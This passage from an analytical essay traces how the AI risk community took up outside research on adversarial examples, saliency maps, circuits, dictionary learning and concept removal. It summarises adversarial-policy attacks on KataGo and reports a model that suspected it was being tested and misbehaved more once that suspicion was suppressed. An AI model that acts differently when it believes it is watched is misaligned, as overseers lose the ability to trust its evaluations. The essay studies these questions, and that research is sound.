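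The formula also suggests that the link is weak, since reducing the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the limit only from 0.023 to 0.031. Madry's group had also made a network more robust at some cost in ordinary accuracy. Anyone who feared speeding up AI had more reason to avoid interpretability research, because Zeiler and Fergus had used their pictures to improve AlexNet. Yet Muehlhauser had tentatively recommended it in 2013.

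None of these documents shows anyone turning down work on adversarial examples for fear of advancing AI. *Pragmatic AI Safety* does take that fear seriously, and addresses it topic by topic. For example, it recommends research on honest systems over truthful ones, because a truthful system has to be accurate, and making it more accurate means making it more capable. An honest system only has to report what it believes.

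### Lack of training in machine learning

The shortage of machine learning expertise that Open Philanthropy found in 2015 seems to have persisted. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in machine learning venues, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats his list. The researchers say that they already work with everybody they want to talk to, that they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. The second reason suggests a lack of expertise, though writing such a paper takes much more training than reading one.

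The membership of the community also changed. Sam Bowman's 2022 guide for newcomers lists the influential people in AI safety. For the period before the deep learning revolution, it lists Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the institutions MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Its core group for 2022 has thirteen people, none of them from the earlier three. Three of the thirteen, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Bowman warns that the list is subjective and contentious. If it is roughly right, the community turned to deep learning largely by gaining members who already knew the subject, and much less by persuading existing members.

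This fits the record, since machine learning researchers wrote *Concrete Problems* and OpenAI's post on adversarial examples, and did the work that the Stanford grants paid for. MIRI's agenda of July 2016 is an apparent exception, since Yudkowsky co-wrote it and it used a good deal of outside work. It shows that older members could read this literature once they had a reason to. MIRI then did little of the research the agenda proposed, as one would expect of an institute whose staff had the training to read such papers but not to add to them.

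However, MIRI was partly responsible for the lack of training. An institute that chooses to work on problems in logic will hire logicians, who are unlikely to come across papers on image classifiers. If that is what happened, the 2014 rules are the deeper cause.

### Separate venues and mutual distrust

Many mainstream researchers wanted nothing to do with talk of superintelligence. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how one feels about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These are recollections, but they are consistent with Olah's 2016 announcement of *Concrete Problems*, which distanced itself from the older debate.

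This distrust also affects the count of outside work. Researchers who privately worried about catastrophe had a reason to leave that worry out of their papers, as Hendrycks and his co-authors largely did in 2021. The test of stated purpose will misclassify such people as outsiders, and some of the work from 2013 to 2017 may have come from people closer to the AI risk community than their papers suggest.

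Andrus and colleagues trace the distance between the communities to their histories. AI safety grew out of fear of extinction, fair machine learning out of concern about inequality, and research on robots and other automated systems that work around people out of concern about physical accidents. By 2018 fairness researchers had their own conference, while AI safety researchers were still meeting at workshops and panels attached to the large AI conferences. AI safety researchers also worked at the most general level and treated machine learning as merely a tool. If they saw it that way, they would not have expected to learn much from the faults of one tool. Andrus and colleagues base this account on the history of the fields and do not measure it.

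Bowman also cites political differences. Fairness researchers tend to be openly on the left and hostile to large technology companies, while AI safety researchers avoid contentious political topics and try to build coalitions. He thinks this difference comes from the problems each group works on. A law in the United States or Europe can do a lot about most present harms, but it cannot stop a dangerous project in another country and may put the most careful laboratories at a disadvantage.

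Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics researchers by mapping who had written papers together. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were connected through at most five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The gap is real but not enormous. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. With random labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields, which suggests that the fields were not isolated from each other.

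Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers and found that the two groups became more alike over the years, mostly because the safety papers changed. They caution that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence by making scientific prose more alike in general.

Both studies are seriously limited as evidence about slow uptake. Roytburg and Miller's data begins in 2020 and the ethics papers in the other study begin in 2018, so neither describes the communities of 2014. Both also count robustness research as safety, which puts Madry's group and MIRI in the same category, so they don't measure the gap between AI risk researchers and most of the outside work. They are informative about fairness, but provide little evidence about why MIRI was slow to cite work on saliency maps.

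Distance probably slowed uptake because people tend to hear of new papers from colleagues, and few members of the AI risk community had colleagues who worked on image classifiers. It cannot have been a complete barrier, since the papers were free to read online and *Research priorities* was drafted with feedback from machine learning researchers.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Much of the record fits more than one explanation. AI risk researchers may have taken an early interest in verification because they wanted proof, or because they knew logic and had never trained a network. *Concrete Problems* came from machine learning researchers, newcomers who brought both skills and contacts, so its origin fits equally well with older members' lack of machine learning training and with their social distance from the field. MIRI's 2014 agenda would have looked much the same whether its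 writers mainly wanted to avoid crowded research areas or to avoid speeding up AI.

Fairness research is a better test of these explanations. Much of it needed no experiments on networks. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness was mathematical, and the field was still small when its first workshop met in 2014. If the main obstacle had been crowding, a lack of proofs or a lack of training, fairness should have been among the first topics the AI risk community used. But the 2016 agendas made almost no use of it. The theorems about conflicting criteria came too late for them, although earlier work was available. The remaining explanations are social distance and the view that fairness and AI risk were different problems. These are hard to separate, because people who think a problem is different have little reason to meet those who work on it.

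The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants are evidence against some of the other explanations. If fear of speeding up AI had been widespread, the institute probably would not have paid for research on when learned models fail. Distrust also did not stop university researchers from accepting the money. The AI risk community was short of machine learning skills, and paying people who had them was a more convincing division of labour than MIRI's, because the funder had to find out who was working on what.

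Citation delays are less useful for telling the explanations apart. The two longest delays were for papers on visualization, which could suggest caution about capabilities, but Szegedy and colleagues' paper would have had about as long a delay had it not been cited in a single question in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

That question shows that at least one contributor had come across the paper within about a year and seen why it might matter for systems that take actions, so the community was not wholly closed to outside work. It also shows that making the connection took little effort. MIRI had good reasons in 2014 not to run experiments on image classifiers, but those reasons do not explain why its agenda did not mention that such experiments had already produced some of the best evidence for its argument about testing.

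## How far later alignment research has relied on this work

If the outside work later helped with the problems that worried the AI risk community, taking it up slowly probably did some harm. Otherwise, the people who said it addressed different problems were largely right. Such work could help by warning that a problem exists or by supplying a method for solving it, and robustness research has done much better at warning.

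### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, to test the hope that very capable systems would stop making the kind of errors that adversarial examples exploit. They wrote that adversarial examples had inspired the work, and several of them were at FAR AI, so this is a clear case of AI risk researchers building on outside work.

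KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's suggestions with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions. Wang and colleagues trained a second program entirely on games against fixed copies of KataGo. When this attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies, but it had no access to that network's weights. The attacker started with random weights and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

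The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple ban on early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. With 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring, much as image classifiers had given wrong labels with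 high confidence. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against the retrained program. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

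Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem. They thought Go should be an easy case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a player gives up nothing by becoming harder to exploit. They also knew which attack to defend against, and people can teach a novice to avoid it.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions, which had continued since 2022. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this was why it misjudged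 large rings. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
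| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. They look nearly the same to a person, but a program that had learned to handle one version still lost to the next. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and used it to win 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to counter them, so Tseng and colleagues thought a faster way of finding attacks might eventually produce a robust program. One proposal they cite for this, relaxed adversarial training, comes from 2019 posts by Paul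 Christiano and Evan Hubinger, AI risk researchers who were adapting a method from outside their community.

These experiments are strong evidence that capability alone doesn't remove exploitable errors. They are weaker evidence about a system that trains against a reward model, because the Go attackers were trained only to beat one opponent. Still, ordinary training for a higher score was enough for them to find the ring without human ingenuity, as predicted in the argument about reward models.

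### Image classifiers after a decade

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. On CIFAR-10, when attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the best model correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images. Madry's group reached 45.8% with the same limit in 2017, although against a different attack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the best figure is 62.12%. Both records date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard.

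Making a model more robust still lowers its accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model labels 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, 12.2 percentage points below the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points between robust ImageNet models and ordinary models of the same design.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the losses. For training pictures of ideal quality it is

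$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy and predicted that robustness would level off near 90%. Their own best network reached 74%. Getting to 90% with the same methods would take 25,000 of the fastest chips about 3,000 years.

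They also tested people on attacked pictures that had fooled this network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. In roughly a tenth of attacked pictures, the attack had made the original label a poor description. The study was small, but it suggests that perfect robustness under these rules is impossible and that the real shortfall is nearer 15 points than 25. It also weakens one of adversarial training's main advantages, that a researcher can reuse the original label after altering the picture.

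In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini presented the field's history to alignment researchers as a warning. He estimates that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily until 2020, when one could have projected that it would reach about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off.

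Carlini also demonstrated how unreliable the published defences could be, using one from a leading security conference. Its designers had tested it with an attack that was supposed to lower the classifier's accuracy but raised it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests showed most of the decade's improvised defences to be flawed.

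Image classifiers are the easy case for adversarial robustness research, because everyone agrees what counts as an error and attackers can use the gradient to find one. Carlini could check a new image defence in two days, but thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can still get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but developers have made this much harder.

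It therefore seems unlikely that a few AI risk researchers would have solved robustness by joining in 2014, though they might have gained a better sense of which plans to avoid. Carlini's main advice to alignment researchers was to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples too. Nobody could have given that advice with much confidence in 2014, since most of the failed defences came later, but by the end of 2017 many defences had failed.

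Carlini also argued that attacks are useful even to people who don't expect an attacker. If someone trying to make a system fail can't do it, the system probably won't fail by accident either. This reasoning depends on the attacker being skilled, however, and past tests of image defences mostly gave false reassurance because the attackers were weak.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Interpretability research also risked false reassurance, because researchers had often judged saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most, by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple tests. The colleagues included Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples; Moritz Hardt, who had worked on fairness; and Been Kim, who had worked on evaluating explanations.

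The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The second test trains a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network can memorise the labels, but they no longer have any real connection to the pictures for a map to reveal.

Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which developed from Zeiler and Fergus's projections, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

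Some results depended on how one compared the maps. Two other methods multiply gradients by pixel values or do something similar, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. But a person looking at the maps could easily have missed that the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched the original.

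*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that whether a method passes the first test depends on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The tests can show that a map is insensitive to the network in a particular setting, but nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

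MIRI's 2016 agenda cited Simonyan and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus. Anyone who based a safety plan on saliency maps at that time would have had to recheck it in 2018. The idea of testing an interpretability method on an untrained network stayed in use longer than some of the methods.

### Circuits

The clearest influence is that of feature visualization on circuits research, because Chris Olah worked on both. He had moved from Google to OpenAI by the time he, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In* (2020). They studied GoogLeNet, the network behind many of the 2017 feature visualizations, and tried to explain how its units detect what they respond to.

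Olah and colleagues called a group of connected units a circuit. In one of their examples, a unit that responds to cars receives input from units in the layer below that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and largely negative for the reverse arrangement. The weights therefore show that the unit detects windows above wheels.

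"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) took its way of finding out what units respond to from the earlier work on feature visualization. It gave seven kinds of evidence that certain units detect curves, and the first two were images made by feature visualization and the photographs that activated the unit most. The paper's new method was to read the weights between units that were already understood. This helped with a weakness the team had acknowledged in 2018, that pictures of units don't show how those units affect one another. The researchers could also write the weights of a curve detector by hand and get similar behaviour, which was another of the seven kinds of evidence and stronger than anything in the earlier work.

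Some units respond to several unrelated things, an old problem that circuits made worse. GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and a circuit that includes such a unit is hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks pack several features into the same units, an idea called superposition. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the overlaps do little harm.

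### Dictionary learning

Under superposition, the meaningful parts of a layer are directions, and researchers have to find them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a small language model at Anthropic using dictionary learning. They trained a second network to rewrite each list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

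$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d .$$

The list $f$ records how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction for one entry. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to the original. The second penalizes every active entry, so the network learns to use few at a time. In the run the researchers examined most closely, they turned 512 units into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences, and the features were generally much easier to interpret than the units.

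In 2024 Anthropic applied dictionary learning to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. When researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Radford and colleagues had done much the same in 2017 with a single unit that tracked sentiment in a language model.

Much of this work on dictionary learning had precedents outside the AI risk community. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse combinations of features to explain how the brain's visual system responds to images, and other researchers later applied the idea to word embeddings. Dictionary learning also fits both sides of the earlier dispute about units and directions, because it searches for meaningful directions instead of choosing them at random. The new parts were the scale, the application to language models and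 the search for features connected with deception and other dangers.

In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic combined dictionary features with circuits in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tracing how features influence one another within a single answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

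Other results from 2025 were less encouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts and found that dictionary features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team then gave dictionary learning a lower priority. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal outside the AI risk community, had proposed such probes in 2016. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied dictionary learning to language models with random weights, a check similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. The features received about the same automatic interpretability ratings as features from trained models.

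In a 2023 series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that AI safety researchers worked in isolation and had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. The idea they called superposition, for example, overlapped with a large literature on "entangled" representations and how to disentangle them. Casper also thought they relied too much on hand-picked examples and too rarely showed that their tools were useful for practical tasks.

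DeepMind's result supports the second complaint. The first is harder to assess. *Towards Monosemanticity* discusses earlier work on sparse features at some length, and applying an old method to a new kind of network is ordinary scientific progress. If Casper is right about other cases, though, the community was still wasting effort ten years after AlexNet because it did not know about outside work.

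### Removing concepts from language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender from word embeddings by deleting one direction. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that most of the information remained. They trained a classifier on the altered embeddings to recover the original gender association of strongly gendered words. It was right about 89% of the time, compared with 98% on the original embeddings. This confirmed the suspicion that stereotyped words stay close together after one direction is removed.

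Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the deletion. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear classifier did better than guessing. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repetition with an exact formula. They proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept $Z$ from activations $X$ exactly when

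$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad\text{for every } z,$$

which means that the average activation is the same whatever the value of the concept. The formula makes the smallest change that achieves this. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and so may the later layers of the language model.

The influence of fairness research is easy to trace here, since each paper was meant to fix a fault in the previous approach. A related technique has also helped with one of the AI risk community's central worries. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so it was unclear whether it behaved well only for that reason. Researchers found directions in its activations associated with this suspicion and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Taylor and colleagues had objected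 in 2016 that interpretability research did not address systems that might mislead their supervisors. This experiment begins to address such systems, although nobody knows whether the technique would work on a model that concealed its aims competently.

### What language models know

Work on calibration carried over to language models with little change. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Further training on human preferences made them overconfident, but dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. Guo and colleagues had recommended the same method for image classifiers.

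A temperature corrects the stated confidence but doesn't stop a model from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual way of scoring tests, which gives no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

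$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so it pays to answer only when one is at least 75% sure.

This work helps with unintentional errors. It helps much less with a system that could give the right answer but has an incentive to give a different one, which was the case MIRI worried about. Calibration tests also still need questions with known answers, as they did in 2017.

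### Subjects of current safety papers

Silva and Oduro classified by subject the safety papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents that MIRI had favoured, fell from 17.6% of the papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while research on attacking, defending, restricting and evaluating models rose from 18% to 60%.

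These percentages exaggerate the decline of agent foundations. The number of papers on it stayed roughly the same, with six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of the 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Conference papers also leave out much of this research, which appears on forums. Still, almost none of the growth in published safety research was in the kind of work that MIRI chose in 2014, and much of it was in subjects that outsiders had opened up by 2017.

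The new papers may not descend from the old ones. Silva and Oduro connect the shift with the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and companies a reason to pay for defences. Much of that work might exist even if nobody had published on adversarial examples in 2013. Two groups independently found nearly the same attack that year, so work that shares a subject, or even a method, can have separate origins. The figures also omit many of the most direct descendants of the outside work, because the classification doesn't count research on robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow models as safety research.

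Shared researchers, citations and stated motivations are better evidence that later research relied on this work. Wang and colleagues named adversarial examples as their inspiration, and Olah carried a method from one project to the next. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues cites the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, though citations can be a courtesy. The evidence is thinner for the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the algebra resembles the earlier work on gender but is simple enough that people could have thought of it independently.

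Even if we were certain that later alignment research built on this work, we would not know how much harm the delay did. Dictionary learning and concept removal became useful to the AI risk community only once there were language models capable enough to worry about, and in 2014 there were none. A researcher who started on interpretability that year would have spent several years on image classifiers first. Olah did roughly that, and it seems to have been good preparation.
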